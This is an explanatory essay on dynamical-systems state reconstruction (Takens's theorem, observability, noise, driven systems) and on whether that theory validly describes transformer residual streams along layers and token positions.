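# What dynamical systems reconstruction theory can and cannot say about transformer internals

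## What is state reconstruction, and what happens inside a transformer?

State reconstruction is a technique for recovering the full condition of a system from a short record of incomplete measurements. It comes from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of things that change over time by a rule. *Attractor Reconstruction I* (Sauer, 2006) describes how Showalter and colleagues tried it on a chemical reactor in 1992. They recorded a single voltage from a bromide electrode, combined readings taken 13 seconds apart, and learned enough about the reaction to steer it into a regular cycle by adjusting the inflow of chemicals.

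A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost all current language models. It also works on a sequence, here of words and word fragments, and for each item it computes a long list of numbers whose meaning nobody specified in advance. Since about 2024, several researchers have proposed that reconstruction theory explains part of what those numbers contain. Evaluating this proposal requires some vocabulary from both reconstruction theory and transformer research.

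### A point on a circle

A system's *state* is everything about it at one moment that is needed to determine what it does next. For a point that moves around a circle, turning by the same angle at each time step, the state is one number, its current angle. If chance plays a part, the state determines the probabilities of what comes next. In their textbook chapter *Go with the flow*, Mainieri, Cvitanović and Spiegel give the example of today's temperature, which is not enough to predict tomorrow's, so the state of the weather has to include much more.

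The sequence of states a system passes through is its *trajectory*. With a step of 30 degrees and a start at 60, the point moves through 60, 90, 120, 150 and so on, returning to 60 after twelve ticks. The system is *autonomous* because the next angle depends only on the present one. If somebody nudged the point by a varying amount at every tick, the system would be *driven*, and the present angle alone would no longer determine the next one.

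Now suppose the point could also start off the circle, and a force drew it back towards it. Every trajectory would end up on the circle, so the circle would be the *attractor*, the set of states where trajectories settle in the long run. An attractor can also be a single resting point, or something much more intricate, like the butterfly-shaped attractor of the Lorenz system, three simple equations whose solutions never repeat.

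Now suppose an observer sees only the cosine of the angle, which is the point's horizontal position if the circle has radius 1. The rule that turns the full state into the measurement is called the *observation function*. This one loses information, because a reading of 0.5 could come from an angle of either 60 or −60 degrees.

The observer waits one tick, and the point moves 30 degrees. If it was at 60 degrees, it is now at 90, and the new reading is 0. If it was at −60, it is now at −30, and the new reading is 0.866. With both readings, the observer can now tell the two cases apart. The *delay vector* lists the current reading followed by a fixed number of earlier ones, so here it is (0, 0.5) in the first case and (0.866, 0.5) in the second. The *delay map* is the function that sends each state to its delay vector.

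This works for every angle on the circle. Write $\varphi_t$ for the angle at tick $t$, $\alpha$ for the step and $y_t=\cos\varphi_t$ for the reading. The previous reading was $y_{t-1}=\cos(\varphi_t-\alpha)$, and a little trigonometry gives

$$\sin\varphi_t=\frac{y_{t-1}-y_t\cos\alpha}{\sin\alpha}.$$

The observer already has the cosine of the current angle. The formula supplies the sine, and the two together fix the angle.

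The delay vectors of all possible states form an ellipse. It is a squashed, tilted version of the original circle, but each point belongs to exactly one angle, and nearby angles give nearby points. A map that sends different inputs to different outputs is *injective*. If it is also smooth, with a smooth inverse on its image, it is an *embedding*. The squashing is unavoidable. The notes *State-Space Reconstruction* (2007) explain that an observer can at best identify the hidden state up to a smooth change of coordinates, because any smooth relabelling of the hidden states would produce the same measurements.

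The method can fail, for example when the step is 180 degrees. Points at 60 and −60 degrees both have cosine 0.5, and they jump to 240 and 120 degrees, where both have cosine −0.5. Both points produce 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5 without end, so no record of any length can separate them. In the formula, $\sin\alpha$ is zero, and on the plot, the ellipse collapses to a line segment.

Replacing the cosine with another instrument does not help if that instrument also gives one continuous reading. Sauer proves this by taking the reading at a point and subtracting the reading at the opposite point. Moving half a turn reverses the sign of this difference, so it must be zero somewhere in between. There, a point and its opposite give equal readings. Since a step of 180 degrees only swaps the two points, their readings remain equal at every later step.

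Steps close to 180 degrees cause a different problem, because they amplify measurement error. At 179 degrees, two readings still determine the angle, and the delay map is an embedding. But the formula divides by 0.017, so an error of 0.01 in the earlier reading shifts the computed sine by 0.57. At 30 degrees, the same error shifts it by 0.02. *A Takens Embedding under Stochastic Coordinate Erasure* (Choi, 2026) also uses circles to separate the question of whether the readings determine the state from the question of whether anyone could compute the state from them with imperfect instruments. The number of readings does not settle the second question.

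The idea applies to much more than circles. Packard, Crutchfield, Farmer and Shaw published it in 1980 as a conjecture supported by pictures. Gershenfeld, in *Finding Hidden Meaning*, calls their article "beautiful, profound, narrowly misguided, and ultimately impactful". In 1981, Floris Takens proved that, under certain conditions, the idea works for almost any smooth system and almost any smooth measurement. The standard demonstration records one of the Lorenz system's three variables and plots each reading against two earlier ones. The plot shows a somewhat bent version of the system's butterfly shape. *Delay-coordinate reconstruction and conditional-moment causal diagnostics in stochastic systems* (2026) poses the general problem as whether a finite list of past measurements can serve as coordinates for an unobserved state.

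### Inside a transformer

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model stores a list of numbers for each token, called its *token vector*. Llemma-7B, a model for mathematical text, has 32,016 tokens, each with a vector of 4,096 numbers, according to *Probing the topology of the space of tokens with structured prompts* (Robinson, Dey and Kushner, 2025). Machine-learning researchers usually call these vectors "embeddings", but a table of token vectors need not be an embedding in the mathematical sense. Ng and Kutz (2026) warn in a footnote to *Linear Recurrent Neural Networks as Time-Delay Embeddings* that topologists may mean something different by the word.

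The token vector is the starting value of the *residual stream*, the vector that the model keeps for each position in the text. A transformer consists of a stack of layers, and every layer adds something to the residual stream at every position. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for studying the insides of language models, write the update in two steps. In lightly adapted notation, if $x_i^{l}$ is the vector at position $i$ on entry to layer $l$, then

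$$\tilde{x}_i^{\,l}=x_i^{l}+\mathrm{Attn}^l(x_1^{l},\dots,x_i^{l}),\qquad x_i^{l+1}=\tilde{x}_i^{\,l}+\mathrm{FFN}^l(\tilde{x}_i^{\,l}).$$

Attn is the attention block and FFN is the feed-forward layer. The formulas omit a normalisation step that rescales the vectors. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) bases its analysis on this fact. A *hidden state* is the value of the residual stream at one layer and one position.

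The attention block consists of several *heads* that run in parallel. Each head multiplies the vector at every position by three learned matrices and so obtains three shorter vectors, a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. For position $i$, the head compares the query with the key of each position $j$ up to and including $i$, turns the results into weights, and forms a weighted average of the values:

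$$a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})},\qquad \mathrm{head}_i=W_O\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}\,v_j.$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and $W_O$ is a fourth learned matrix that returns the average to the width of the residual stream. The block's output is the sum over heads. The expression for $a_{ij}$ is the *softmax*, which converts any list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. If three positions have scores of 2, 1 and 0 after the division by $\sqrt{d}$, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The queries and keys determine only these weights, which scale what each position contributes through its value and $W_O$.

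A weighted average does not depend on the order of its terms, so the model needs another source of information about token order. Older models add a position-dependent vector to each token vector at the start. Most recent models instead apply position information to the queries and keys, using rotary positional embedding (a third use of the word "embedding"). Order matters if we want to treat earlier tokens as delayed readings, because a delay vector is an ordered list.

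The *feed-forward layer* treats each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x)=\sigma(xW_{\mathrm{in}})\,W_{\mathrm{out}}.$$

The intermediate vector is typically four times as wide as the residual stream. This layer never mixes positions, so within the network, an earlier token can affect the hidden state at a later one only through attention.

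After the last layer, another matrix turns the hidden state at the final position into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The program that runs the model picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the network again. This is the *generation loop*. Robinson and colleagues describe it as a shift on a window of $n$ vectors, in which the oldest vector drops out, the others move up one place, and the newly computed one goes at the end.

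### Two directions to follow

A transformer's hidden states form a grid, with one column for each token and one row for each layer. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so a text of ten tokens fills 320 cells, each holding 4,096 numbers. We can follow the hidden states across tokens or through layers, so "the trajectory of a transformer" can mean two different things.

Moving along the *layer axis* means following a single token up through the layers. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) do this with Llama 3.1 8B. They record the residual stream at the last token of each text, before every attention block and every feed-forward layer, and treat the resulting 64 vectors as a process that unfolds in time. This is time only by analogy, so the Alignment Forum post *Transformer Dynamics* uses the phrase "pseudo-time steps".

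A trajectory along the *position axis* stays at a single layer and moves from token to token. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) call this the horizontal trajectory and call the path from layer to layer the vertical trajectory. They use the horizontal trajectory to ask whether nearby starting points drift apart as a model generates text. They class the vertical trajectory as non-autonomous because each layer has its own weights, so the rule changes at every step.

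No operation in the network turns the hidden state at one position into the hidden state at the next position in the same layer. The network computes each hidden state from the layer below, using the states at its own position and all earlier positions. Moving along the position axis therefore follows the order of the text but not the order of computation, which runs from layer to layer.

### The proposal, and two questions inside it

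In this proposal, the hidden states form a trajectory and attention gathers the delayed readings. Ostrow, Eisen and Fiete (2024) gave an early statement of it in *Delay Embedding Theory of Neural Sequence Models*. They wrote that transformers and state-space models, a rival family of sequence models, "can both be viewed as delay embeddings" because both operate over a history and can infer variables that are not in the input. They were motivated by language, where a model must infer a meaning that the text never states directly in order to reply coherently, much as the observer of the circle has to infer a sine from cosines.

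In the circle example, suppose a small transformer receives the successive cosines in place of tokens. At each position, the starting vector contains only the current reading, say 0. An attention head that puts its weight on the previous position brings over the earlier reading, 0.5, and the residual addition places it in the same vector. If the two readings lie along different directions, they stay distinct after the addition, and the hidden state now contains the delay vector (0, 0.5), which determines the angle. The feed-forward layer can then compute the next cosine. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems* (Duthé, Evangelou and colleagues, 2025) assigns the same roles in the one-layer transformers it studies, with attention assembling a state from past observations and the feed-forward layer approximating the rule that moves the state forward. The match between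 the attention formula and a delay map can be checked algebraically, and it is imperfect because softmax weights cannot be negative or larger than 1.

Here, the system with the hidden state is the *source*, whatever produced the input. The input sequence provides the readings, and the transformer does the reconstruction. Researchers can test this idea by choosing a source whose full state is known and checking whether the transformer's hidden states contain the part of the source's state that the model never received. Ostrow and colleagues did this with one variable of the Lorenz system. *Transformers for dynamical systems learn transfer operators in-context* (2026) reports delay embedding in transformers that forecast systems that were not in their training data.

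In a different project with almost the same description, the *transformer itself* is the system with the hidden state, its outputs are the readings, and a human analyst does the reconstructing. Robinson and colleagues sent Llemma-7B one token at a time, recorded probabilities over its responses, and used the list of probabilities as coordinates for the token, without using the stored token vectors. Their own Takens-style theorem gives conditions under which such coordinates preserve the arrangement of the token vectors up to continuous deformation. This method recovers the model's starting point for each query, not the hidden states that follow. *Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models* (2025) likewise treats a model's next-token probabilities as a partial observation of its full state, and tries to compensate for the missing information by using delay vectors of those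 probabilities.

Knowing whether a transformer can reconstruct its source doesn't tell us whether an analyst can reconstruct the transformer's hidden states from its outputs, or vice versa. If a transformer receives cosines from the point that jumps by 180 degrees, nothing in its input distinguishes 60 degrees from −60, so no transformer can reconstruct the source, even if an analyst can work out every hidden state from the model's outputs. If the step is instead 30 degrees, the hidden states might contain the angle exactly, along with hundreds of other numbers that don't affect the predictions. The model has then reconstructed the source, but an analyst who sees only the predictions cannot reconstruct the hidden states.

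Arguments for the framework sometimes conflate what an analyst can recover about a model's internal state with what the model recovers about the source of its training data. Project Navi's *Takens' Embedding & Attractor Reconstruction*, the documentation of a software tool, takes one number per attention head at each step of generation and treats the series as a delay embedding from which an analyst can recover the model's internal state. For theoretical support, it cites evidence that transformers represent the hidden states of the source that generated their training data. To connect this evidence to the claim about the analyst, the number measured at each head must depend on that representation in a way that preserves it, and Project Navi lists this as a test still to be done.

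## What do the reconstruction theorems guarantee, and under what conditions?

Researchers who say that a transformer reconstructs its source, or that an analyst can reconstruct a transformer, mostly appeal to Takens's 1981 theorem. The theorem comes from *Detecting strange attractors in turbulence*, in which Takens asked whether the irregular flow of fluid between two cylinders, one of them rotating, came from a low-dimensional attractor. The experimenters had measured one component of the velocity at one point in the fluid, and one of their recordings had 8,192 readings.

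### Takens's theorem

Suppose the states of a system form a compact manifold $M$ of dimension $d$. A manifold is a space that looks like ordinary $d$-dimensional space near each of its points, as a circle looks like a line ($d=1$) and the surface of a ball looks like a plane ($d=2$). Compact means, roughly, that it is bounded and has no missing points. A fixed rule $f$ moves each state to the next one, and both $f$ and its inverse are smooth. The observation function $h$ is also smooth and gives one real number for each state. Takens proved that for generic pairs $(f,h)$, the map

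$$F(x)=\bigl(h(x),\,h(f(x)),\,\dots,\,h(f^{2d}(x))\bigr)$$

is an embedding of $M$ in a space of $2d+1$ dimensions. "Smooth" here means at least twice continuously differentiable. The formula lists $2d+1$ readings forward in time, but because $f$ has an inverse, the same result holds for readings that go backward, which is the delay map.

The number $2d+1$ comes from counting dimensions. The map fails to be injective if two different states give the same $k$ readings. Specifying a pair of states takes $2d$ numbers, and each reading that has to match adds one equation. If $k$ is at most $2d$, there are enough unknowns to satisfy all the equations, so matches can occur, and a small change to the instrument may move them without removing them. With $2d+1$ readings, the equations outnumber the unknowns, and typically no pair satisfies them all. For example, a closed curve has $d=1$, and it may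 have to cross itself when drawn on a plane, but in three dimensions a small change is typically enough to remove any crossing.

Sauer turns the counting into a probability estimate. Covering the set of states with boxes of width $\varepsilon$ takes about $\varepsilon^{-d}$ boxes, which form about $\varepsilon^{-2d}$ pairs. After a random perturbation of the map, the images of any given pair overlap with probability about $\varepsilon^{k}$, so the chance that at least one pair overlaps is about $\varepsilon^{k-2d}$. For a curve ($d = 1$) and boxes of width 0.01, there are 10,000 pairs. With three readings ($k = 3$), each pair has roughly a one-in-a-million chance of overlapping, for a total of 1 percent. This total shrinks as the boxes get smaller, but with two readings ($k = 2$) it does not.

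The $2d+1$ readings are sufficient but not always necessary. Two cosine readings were enough to identify the point on a circle. Two are not enough on the same circle if the instrument reports $\cos\varphi+\cos 2\varphi$, with the step still at 30 degrees. The angles 106.8 and −106.8 degrees then both give −1.122, and both gave −0.667 one tick earlier. The delay vectors form a closed curve in the plane that crosses itself, and a slight change to the instrument only shifts the crossing. A third reading separates these two angles but not 136.8 and −76.8 degrees, which both produce −0.667, −1.122, −0.667. This coincidence occurs because the instrument is symmetric under reflection. Almost any slight asymmetry would remove it, and the word "generic" allows for such exceptions.

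The counting argument assumes that the readings can vary independently. This is plausible for $2d+1$ separate instruments, a case Hassler Whitney settled in 1936. *Stable Takens' Embeddings for Linear Dynamical Systems* (2010) emphasises that Takens instead has one instrument and a system that moves. If a state is not on a short cycle, its first $2d$ successors are all different points, and Takens can adjust $h$ near each of them without affecting the others. The points repeat on a short cycle, so the proof treats short cycles first. It assumes that, after one trip around the cycle, small displacements in the system's characteristic directions grow or shrink by different factors (the eigenvalues).

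Sauer shows why the factors have to differ. Suppose that at a resting point, two independent directions scale by the same factor at every step. Some combination of the two leaves the first reading unchanged. Because that combination scales by the same factor, it also leaves every later reading unchanged, so no number of delays reveals it.

### How much "almost every" covers

Takens's generic pairs form an open and dense set. Dense means that every bad pair has good pairs arbitrarily close to it, and open means that a good pair stays good under small enough changes. Together, these properties don't guarantee that a randomly chosen pair is likely to work. For example, every fraction between 0 and 1 can sit inside its own tiny open interval, with the lengths of the intervals adding up to at most 0.01. The intervals together form an open and dense set, yet a random number between 0 and 1 misses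 them at least 99 percent of the time.

For this reason, *Prevalence* (Hunt, Sauer and Yorke, 1992) defined a notion closer to probability. A property is prevalent if there is some fixed distribution of random perturbations such that adding one to any given function produces the property with probability 1. Later reconstruction theorems use this stronger notion for the observation function.

The result still depends on which functions the perturbations may come from. *A probabilistic Takens theorem* (2018) gives an example of a system for which every linear observation function fails, regardless of the number of delays. Experimenters often cannot vary the instrument, so *Prevalence of Delay Embeddings with a Fixed Observation Function* (2018) keeps the observation fixed, varies the dynamics, and obtains an embedding theorem for periodic solutions. A trained neural network is a single object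 produced by optimisation, so a theorem about almost every function does not guarantee that the result holds for that network. That would require a separate argument that training avoids the exceptions.

If confusing a few states is acceptable, about half as many readings may be enough. Shroer, Sauer, Ott and Yorke conjectured in 1998 that, for almost every initial state under the distribution of states the system visits, the number of readings only has to exceed the dimension of that distribution, not twice the dimension. Barański, Gutman and Śpiewak proved this for ergodic distributions, which can't be split into parts that the dynamics never mixes, in *On the Shroer–Sauer–Ott–Yorke Predictability Conjecture for Time-Delay Embeddings*. They also found a smooth counterexample to the conjecture as originally worded. The lower threshold is arguably more relevant for a predictor that can tolerate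 rare errors.

### Fractal attractors and filtered readings

Many chaotic attractors are not manifolds because their cross-sections have gaps at every scale. Sauer, Yorke and Casdagli extended the theorem to such sets in 1991 using box-counting dimension. If covering a set with boxes of width $\varepsilon$ takes about $\varepsilon^{-d}$ boxes, its dimension is $d$, which need not be a whole number. For example, the middle-third Cantor set is what remains of an interval after repeatedly removing the middle third of every piece. Covering it takes $2^i$ boxes of width $3^{-i}$, so its dimension is $\log 2/\log 3$, about 0.63.

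Sauer's statement of the theorem assumes that a smooth invertible map $f$ maps a compact set $A$ of box-counting dimension $d$ onto itself, and that the number of readings $n$ is greater than $2d$. It also assumes that, for each period $p$ up to $n$, the set of points with that period has dimension less than $p/2$ and the eigenvalues around each such cycle are distinct. Then for almost every smooth $h$, in the sense of prevalence, the delay map is one-to-one on $A$. It also sends no nonzero tangent vector to zero on any compact piece of a smooth manifold inside $A$.

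The condition on periods rules out the circle with a step of 180 degrees, because every point there has period two and the circle's dimension of 1 is not less than 2/2. For the Lorenz attractor, whose dimension is slightly above 2, the theorem guarantees a one-to-one map from five readings. The familiar butterfly plot uses three, so the theorem does not guarantee its resemblance to the original. *Statistical inference for dynamical systems* (2012) points out that the theorem improves on Takens because the attractor's dimension can be smaller than that of the space around it. Using the three dimensions of the Lorenz equations instead would require seven readings.

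Sauer, Yorke and Casdagli also allowed an observer to combine the readings before using them. Let $B$ be a fixed $n \times w$ matrix, which turns $w$ consecutive readings into $n$ weighted sums. Suppose that $n>2d$, that $B$ has rank $n$ (no row is a combination of the others), and that there are no periodic points with period up to $w$. Then for almost every $h$, the filtered delay map is one-to-one on $A$. Away from short cycles, perturbing $h$ can move the delay vector in any of its $w$ directions. Because $B$ has rank $n$, these perturbations can also move the filtered vector in all $n$ directions, so the same dimension count applies.

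When short cycles exist, $B$ must also meet rank conditions on how it acts on repeating sequences. Suppose a cycle of two points has readings 3 and 5, and $B$ turns four consecutive readings into three averages of neighbouring pairs. This matrix has rank 3, but it gives (4, 4, 4) from either point, so it merges two states that the raw readings distinguish. This is relevant to attention, which also forms weighted sums over earlier positions, although the weights in this theorem are fixed and attention's weights depend on the input.

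### Observability

Control engineers have a closely related theory for cases where they know the equations and need to find out whether a particular sensor is adequate. In the linear version, the state is a vector of $n$ numbers with $x_{t+1}=Ax_t$, and the reading is $y_t=Cx_t$. The initial state is recoverable exactly when the matrix

$$\mathcal{O}=\begin{pmatrix}C\\ CA\\ \vdots\\ CA^{n-1}\end{pmatrix}$$

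has rank $n$. Its rows describe how each of the first $n$ readings depends on the initial state.

Take a train that moves at constant speed, with its position and speed as the state. At every tick, the speed adds to the position. With a sensor for position and a sensor for speed, the two possible matrices are

$$\mathcal{O}_{\text{position}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \mathcal{O}_{\text{speed}}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

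The first has rank 2, so two positions are enough to determine the speed. The second has rank 1, so a passenger who sees only the speedometer cannot learn where the train started, however long they watch.

Here $n$ readings suffice instead of $2n+1$. Two states give identical readings only if their difference gives all zeros, and in a linear system that difference is itself a possible state. We therefore need to check only single states, which span $n$ dimensions, rather than pairs of states, which span $2n$. This also explains why two cosines sufficed on the circle, since the point's horizontal and vertical coordinates rotate by a linear rule. An otherwise good sensor can still fail because of aliasing, in which different motions agree at every sampling time. *Stable Takens' Embedding Theorem for Non-Uniformly-Sampled Linear Systems* (2026) requires a choice of observation and time lag that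 avoids this.

Hermann and Krener extended the rank test to nonlinear systems in 1977. They express the output and its time derivatives as functions of the state. If the gradients of these functions at a state span all $n$ directions, the outputs distinguish that state from its neighbours. The result is local, so a more distant state may still produce the same outputs. Suppose a quantity $x$ decays towards zero and the sensor reports $x^2$. The gradient at $x=1$ is nonzero, so the test succeeds there, but starting from −1 gives the same readings forever as starting from 1.

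Takens's third theorem shows that for generic systems in continuous time, the output and its first $2d$ time derivatives give an embedding of the whole state space. Aeyels, working in control theory, similarly showed in 1981 that for generic systems on a compact $n$-dimensional manifold, $2n+1$ samples of the output distinguish all the states. Takens says he learned of other authors' work on parts of the problem only after finishing his own.

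Takens's theorem covers nearly all systems but doesn't establish anything about a particular one, whereas a rank test can show whether a given system passes or fails. Somebody who has a transformer's weights could in principle test the network directly, as an engineer would, instead of relying on genericity, though checking every pair of states in a large nonlinear network is hard in practice.

### Systems with inputs

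These results all concern autonomous systems, except the part of Hermann and Krener's theory that deals with controls. Jaroslav Stark proved versions for driven systems in 1999. In his set-up, a driver with a $q$-dimensional state evolves by its own fixed rule and influences a second system with a $d$-dimensional state. The observer measures only the second system. Sauer gives two forms of the result, both of which restrict the driver's short cycles.

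With at least $2(d+q)+1$ readings, the delay map is generically an embedding of the driver and the driven system together, so the observer can recover the hidden driver from its effects. With only $2d+1$ readings, the guarantee is weaker. For most driver states, the delay map embeds the corresponding *fibre*, which is the set of states the driven system could be in while the driver is in that state. To use the map, the observer has to know which fibre applies.

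For random inputs, only the fibre version of the theorem applies. Stark, Broomhead, Davies and Huke (2003) treat the whole infinite sequence of inputs as the driver's state and each time step as a shift of one place along it. This driver has infinitely many dimensions, so no finite delay vector can be expected to recover it, which is why *State-Space Reconstruction* calls this treatment of the random case unfortunate. If the inputs are independent draws from a suitable continuous distribution on a compact manifold, $2d+1$ readings generically embed the fibre for almost every input sequence.

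Suppose somebody pushes the train at each tick, changing its speed by an amount $u$. Its position was 0 and is now 1, so it was moving at speed 1 in between. If the push at the end of that interval was 0, the current speed is 1, and if it was 2, the current speed is 3. The same delay vector therefore corresponds to different states under different inputs. An observer who has a record of the pushes can work out the state from the delay vector, but otherwise can only assign probabilities to the possible states.

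### What an embedding preserves

When the delay map $F$ is an embedding, each delay vector determines the next. The inverse $F^{-1}$ converts the current delay vector to a state, $f$ advances that state one step, and $F$ converts the result to the next delay vector. According to *On the regularity of time-delayed embeddings with self-intersections* (2025), this rule for delay vectors is a reliable model of $f$. The two differ only by a smooth change of coordinates.

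A smooth change of coordinates with a smooth inverse preserves periodic orbits and their periods. It also preserves the attractor's dimension, because it multiplies distances on a compact set by bounded factors, which changes the number of boxes needed to cover the attractor by at most a constant factor. Lyapunov exponents, the long-run exponential rates at which nearby trajectories separate or converge, stay the same for a similar reason. If the new coordinates make a separation ten times larger, the measured rate over $t$ ticks rises by $(\ln 10)/t$, which tends to zero as $t$ grows. A map that is only one-to-one and continuous preserves the orbits but can change the dimension and the exponents.

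Reconstruction does not preserve the original coordinates or their meaning. A reconstruction of the weather from temperature readings might contain the air pressure, but the theorem does not specify which combination of coordinates gives it, or guarantee that the combination is linear. Identifying pressure requires comparing the reconstruction with barometer readings. Claims that a hidden state encodes a variable in a particular direction therefore need evidence beyond an embedding theorem.

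An embedding can also change distances a lot. Takens's theorem assumes exact readings and doesn't limit how much an embedding can magnify errors in them, as happened on the circle with steps near 180 degrees.

### Noise and distance

In *State Space Reconstruction in the Presence of Noise*, Casdagli, Eubank and colleagues (1991) studied how well an ideal observer could infer a system's state and predict its future from noisy readings. They defined *distortion*, which describes the uncertainty about the state that remains after seeing the readings, and *noise amplification*, which describes the resulting prediction error even with a perfect model. They found that when the dimension and the Lyapunov exponents are large enough, noise amplification becomes so large that the system's output is random for practical purposes, even though the system is deterministic and no matter how the observer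 combines the readings.

Part of the difficulty is that old readings of a chaotic system become less useful for determining its present state. If errors along some direction double at each tick, a reading from ten ticks ago with an error of 0.001 limits the present position along that direction only to within about 1. Readings taken very close together are also a problem, because they are nearly equal and their small differences disappear in the noise. Ostrow and colleagues use a noisy record of one Lorenz variable to illustrate how too few delays amplify the noise, while too many fold the attractor into so many dimensions that it becomes harder to model.

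Eftekhari, Yap and colleagues (2018), in *Stabilizing embedology*, looked for conditions under which a delay map approximately preserves distances. They call a map $F$ with $M$ readings a stable embedding if there are positive constants $\epsilon_l$ and $\epsilon_u$ such that

$$\epsilon_l\le\frac{\lVert F(x)-F(y)\rVert^2}{M\lVert x-y\rVert^2}\le\epsilon_u$$

for every pair of different states. The closer the two constants are to each other, the more faithful the geometry. For two cosine readings on the circle, they are $(1-|\cos\alpha|)/2$ and $(1+|\cos\alpha|)/2$, where $\alpha$ is the step. At 90 degrees they are equal, and the delay vectors form a perfect circle. At 30 degrees the larger is 14 times the smaller, and at 179 degrees about 13,000 times. But twelve readings at 30 degrees, which cover one full turn, make them equal again. The extra ten readings add nothing to what the observer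 could determine in the absence of noise, and yet they greatly improve the reconstruction.

The theorem assumes that the observation function is drawn at random from a rich family. The delay map is then a stable embedding with high probability if the *stable rank* is large enough compared with the attractor's dimension times a factor that depends on the attractor's volume and how sharply it bends. The stable rank measures how well random observation functions capture the attractor over the chosen window of delays. It typically grows in proportion to the number of readings when the system is fairly predictable, so longer windows help. In highly unpredictable systems, it is likely to level off early, and even very long delay vectors may not give a stable embedding.

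This weakens any argument that infers an accurate reconstruction from a long context window alone. A context of thousands of readings easily exceeds $2d+1$ for a source of modest dimension, but we cannot infer from this how much error the noise will cause.

### Regions the system never visited

In practice an observer often has a single recording, a case Takens addresses in a corollary. For generic choices of the system, observation, starting point and sampling interval, the delay vectors from one trajectory determine only the set that this trajectory approaches in the long run, up to a smooth change of coordinates.

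In the circle example, a record that begins with the point already on the circle contains no information about how quickly the force pulls a stray point back, even if the record is infinitely long and noise-free. Changing the force outside a thin ring around the circle would not change any of the readings. Likewise, if a system has two attractors and all the data come from one, the data contain no information about the other.

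A learned model still makes predictions in those regions, but they come from its architecture and training, not from the recording. *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (Göring, Hess and colleagues, 2024) proves that general-purpose deep-learning methods without suitable built-in structure will generally fail to learn a model that is correct in unobserved parts of the state space, and its experiments show such failures in the main families of methods. Built-in structure can help. For example, if an engineer knows that the equations are low-degree polynomials, data from one region may determine the coefficients and therefore the behaviour everywhere, but this relies on the engineer's assumption about the form of the equations.

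### Conditions to check

A claim that a list of readings reconstructs a state, on the strength of these theorems, has to meet the following conditions.

1. **State and rule.** There is a specified state that evolves by one fixed rule. If inputs also affect it, the claim needs a driven version of the theorem.
2. **Finite dimension.** The relevant states form a compact set of finite dimension $d$.
3. **Invertibility and smoothness.** The rule is smooth and has a smooth inverse, so that different states never merge.
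4. **Observation.** Each reading is a real number that depends smoothly on the state, through the same function every time.
5. **Number of readings.** There are more than $2d$ readings if every state has to be recoverable. For almost every state, more than $d$ can suffice under the conditions of the probabilistic theorems.
6. **Short cycles.** Periodic points with short periods form sets of low enough dimension, and the eigenvalues around each cycle differ.
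7. **Filtering.** If something combines the readings into weighted sums, the weights are fixed, the resulting matrix has full rank with more than $2d$ rows, and it does not merge points on short cycles.
8. **Genericity.** There is a reason to think that this particular rule and observation are not among the exceptions, or a direct test of observability.
9. **Inputs.** For a driven system, the observer knows the inputs, or the driver is itself finite-dimensional and there are enough readings to recover it too.
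10. **Noise.** The delay map keeps different states far enough apart for the precision of the readings.
11. **Coverage.** The claim concerns only states that the recorded trajectories approach or visit, unless further assumptions extend it.

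## Is the residual stream the trajectory of a dynamical system?

The theorems assume a state and a rule that updates it. The candidates for both differ between the layer axis and the position axis, so each axis needs a separate check.

### Through the layers

Fernando and Guitchounts follow the last token's vector from layer to layer. That vector is not strictly a state, because it doesn't determine its value at the next layer by itself. Attention also draws on the vectors at earlier positions, so two texts could give the last token the same vector at layer 10 and different vectors at layer 11. The full state consists of the vectors at all positions, which for ten tokens in Llama 3.1 8B is 40,960 numbers.

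Each layer has its own weights, but a standard way to describe the whole network with one fixed rule is to include the layer number in the state. When the number is 10, the rule applies layer 10 and adds 1 to the number. This makes the system formally autonomous, but no state ever recurs because the layer number never repeats. In a 32-layer model, the trajectory also ends after 32 steps, so there is no long run in which it could settle on an attractor. Recurrent-depth models, which *DiffusionBlocks* (2025) describes, are an exception. They apply the same weights repeatedly, so they already have a fixed rule and could in principle run until they settle.

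The theorems also require that different states never merge. The update $x\mapsto x+F(x)$ keeps them apart if $F$ always changes by at most a fixed fraction of the change in its input, but the standard architecture doesn't enforce this. In the extreme case $F(x)=-x$, the update maps every vector to zero.

Most importantly, an analyst who has the weights can read the whole vector at every layer, whereas reconstruction is for observers who can't. The analyst could choose to record only one entry of the vector at each of the 64 points that Fernando and Guitchounts use. By the dimension count, if the states formed a set of dimension below 32, these 64 readings would be enough to reconstruct them, but the analyst can already read the states directly.

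### From token to token

*ControlJEPA* (2026) writes the movement along the position axis as

$$h_{t+1}=F(h_t,x_{t+1}),$$

where $h_t$ is the last layer's hidden state at token $t$ and $x_{t+1}$ is the next token. This is the form of a driven system, but $h_t$ is again too small to be the state. To process the next token, the network needs the keys and values of all earlier tokens at every layer. *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) therefore uses this whole store as the state. In Llama 3.1 8B, each token adds 65,536 numbers to it.

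With this larger state, the rule is the same at every step, but the state grows. It can't return to an earlier value, so there are no cycles and no attractor in the theorems' sense. Deleting the newest entries restores the previous state, unless the context window was full and the program dropped the oldest token to make room. In that case the previous state can't be recovered, because two texts that differed only in the dropped token have become the same text.

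The incoming tokens drive the model while it processes a given text. When it generates text, each new input is a token sampled from its own output distribution. The theorem of Stark and colleagues for random inputs assumes independent draws from a continuous distribution, but a language model's tokens come from a finite vocabulary, with probabilities that depend on the model's state. Always choosing the most probable token removes the randomness and makes the loop autonomous, but the rule is then no longer smooth, because a tiny change in the scores can change which token is chosen.

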